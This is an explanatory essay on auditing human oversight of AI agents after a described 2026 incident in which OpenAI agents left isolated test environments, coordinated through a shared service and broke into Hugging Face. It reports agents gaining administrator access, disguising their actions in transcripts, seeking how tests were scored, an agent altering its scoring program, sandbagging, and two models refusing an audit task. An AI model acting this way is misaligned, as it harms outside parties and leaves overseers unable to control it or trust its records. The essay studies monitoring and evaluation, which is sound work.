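Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the report's main takeaways. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems happened at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. After the alert, staff took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents gained administrator access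 to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The delay is much longer if the auditor counts from the first signal. OpenAI stopped the tests about 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the team's observations in May. It had warnings well before the break-in, and its main failure was in escalating them and deciding what to do. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

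An auditor should look closely at the decision on 27 June. Responders had already connected the network activity to agents using a shared service as a message board, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed. The auditor would ask what the on-call staff wrote down, who received it, and whether they had a rule for what to do when agents that should be isolated start communicating. The staff may have followed a rule written for ordinary security alerts. The auditor should read the technical report as well as the summary, because the summary's 16-step timeline leaves out the June alert.

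OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal coding, but had not extended them to evaluations like these. It had also switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. That is a sensible reason to remove a block, but a monitor that only reads the transcripts would not have stopped the agents from acting. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools.

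A test that planted flaws only in the monitored work would have missed this gap, however high the monitors scored. Apollo's measure would include it, because the auditor plants flaws across all agent activity, including the parts a company has not thought to monitor.

### What does OpenAI's replay prove?

OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. In August it said they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. According to Diario TI's account of the October post, the monitors would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

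The auditor should first ask which events OpenAI counted. According to its technical report, the agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after they regained access would have come more than three days before the breach. OpenAI probably counted from a later escape, such as one on the night of 9 July, and should explain why.

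A monitor that missed a well-known incident would be hard to defend, but passing the replay is weak evidence that a monitor would catch the next one. OpenAI knew exactly what it was looking for and, in its retrospective reviews, had used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour. It has not published a separate result for a version without this help.

The replay is also a single case. Even if it were a fair sample of future incidents, one success in one attempt would show with 95% confidence only that the catch rate is above 5%. Showing that it is above 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

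Future agents may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that advanced models, including its newer GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. The company also says that it doesn't lower a model's reward in training when monitors flag it, because the model could learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. An auditor should verify this claim, because a monitor used in training can gradually become a less reliable test.

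The replay's most important limit is that it tests only whether the monitors raise an alert. OpenAI received a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. A replay can't show that the person on duty would have reacted differently to an alert in July. It also doesn't measure how many false alarms the new monitors produce on ordinary work, which affects whether people take alerts seriously. OpenAI has not published detection rates, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared.

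The incident in September is better evidence, because the monitors caught something new while it was happening. However, outsiders know about it because the monitors caught it, and nobody can say how many others they missed. OpenAI had earlier pointed out that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported. A reader commenting on *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this a low bar. Employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and an agent avoiding attention would try to hide from them too.

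In a stronger test, outsiders would write new scenarios after OpenAI had finalized its monitors' settings, then run them without warning the staff on duty. They would publish the number of scenarios caught, the time until somebody stopped each one, and the number of false alarms in the same weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's earlier monitoring and found that it may have failed to review about 10% of the internal coding traffic it should have covered.

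### How METR investigated 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the July incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because there was too much material to read themselves.

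The team concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The team first visited for two days and returned twice, partly because its earlier set of transcripts was incomplete.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgments during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

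The investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and published details that embarrassed OpenAI, so their report is much better evidence than the company's word alone. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, argued that it should not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove passages and refuse access next time. The commenter is right about the company's influence.

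For an audit of human oversight, the scope is a bigger limitation than the redactions. OpenAI asked the outsiders about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. The outsiders therefore did not examine why the warning in May went no further or why on-call staff let the test continue in June, and the public account of both comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour and suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. Such experiments might explain the agents' conduct, but an auditor would still have to interview the people who received the alerts.

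Wijk and colleagues used AI models for much of the reading, although they call these models "often-unreliable". In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) list the team's doubts. The models may have made mistakes that nobody caught. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is especially worrying because some of the attacking agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also had no protection against an AI analyst deliberately misleading it.

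The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of those the team evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts to manipulate these records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. An auditor would have to check, preferably by comparing the transcripts with network logs that the agents could not change.

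An investigator can check AI-assisted work by having people verify a random sample of its claims against the original transcripts. If three of 60 claims were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14%. This check finds events that the AI invented or misread. To find events that the AI overlooked, the investigator has to mix in transcripts that people have already labelled, without telling the AI which ones.

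### How accurate are AI auditors?

Hall and Thompson ran a test of that kind. They gave transcripts of AI agents working on METR's test tasks to several models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Human reviewers had already labelled the transcripts for misbehaviour in 2025. The most important kinds of misbehaviour were reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do.

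The researchers compared the models at settings that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. At those settings, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They all caught one agent that had altered its scoring program so that its work would always pass. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have avoided the refusals, but they kept the original wording to compare their results with METR's.

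Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbags without being told to might leave different traces, so the 80% figure may not apply to real cases.

False alarms matter more as the number of transcripts grows. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 65 false alarms among 1,300 harmless transcripts, which an investigation like METR's could check by hand, but 2.5 million among 50 million transcripts a week. Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so their false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%. A model set that strictly would usually catch less, but we can't tell how much less from the results at 5%.

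Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use works because an auditor can correct for known error rates:

*true share* = (*share flagged* − *false-alarm rate*) / (*catch rate* − *false-alarm rate*)

Suppose an AI auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8% of the transcripts from the invented agency's agents. The estimated share of transcripts with real problems is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, even though more than half of the flags are wrong. If the real false-alarm rate were 4.5%, the estimate would rise only to about 4.6%.

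The correction becomes unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. If the AI auditor flagged 5.1% of the transcripts, the estimated rate of misbehaviour would be 0.13% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 0.8% with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Underestimating the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point would therefore make misbehaviour look six times as common. The agency would first have to measure that rate on thousands of its own harmless transcripts.

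Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model is more lenient towards other models from the same company. In the meantime, an auditor could have models from two companies read the same transcripts and send people the cases where the models disagree, though both may miss the same problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigator who arrives after an incident depends on which records the company kept and which questions it wants answered. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, and could plant flaws on days managers did not choose or watch staff respond to real alerts.

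METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a partial precedent. It covers a pilot assessment of the risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. But the assessment ran only from 16 February to 16 March, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test four months later. METR therefore could not observe how OpenAI handled the alerts from that test, which is an argument for keeping evaluators in place.

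In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). No evaluator appears to have published results under either pledge so far, and in November Pistillo and colleagues still described companies and governments as having "expressed interest" in such evaluations. METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic came out that month, but it covered the speed of research rather than oversight.

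Negotiating access to a company's most sensitive systems can take more than two months, so the lack of results doesn't mean the companies have abandoned the idea. An auditor would treat the pledges like any other promised fix and ask for signed contracts, start dates and a list of the systems the evaluators may access. The contracts should also specify who can end the arrangement, because an evaluator whom the company can remove at will has the same reason for caution that Wijk and colleagues described. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, and note that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require embedded evaluators.

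Evaluators who stay for years may become friendly with the staff they assess, so the company could rotate them. Confidentiality need not prevent publication of the most useful results. For example, a company could report that its staff caught 14 of 20 planted flaws, and took up to nine hours to stop each one they caught, without revealing how its models work.
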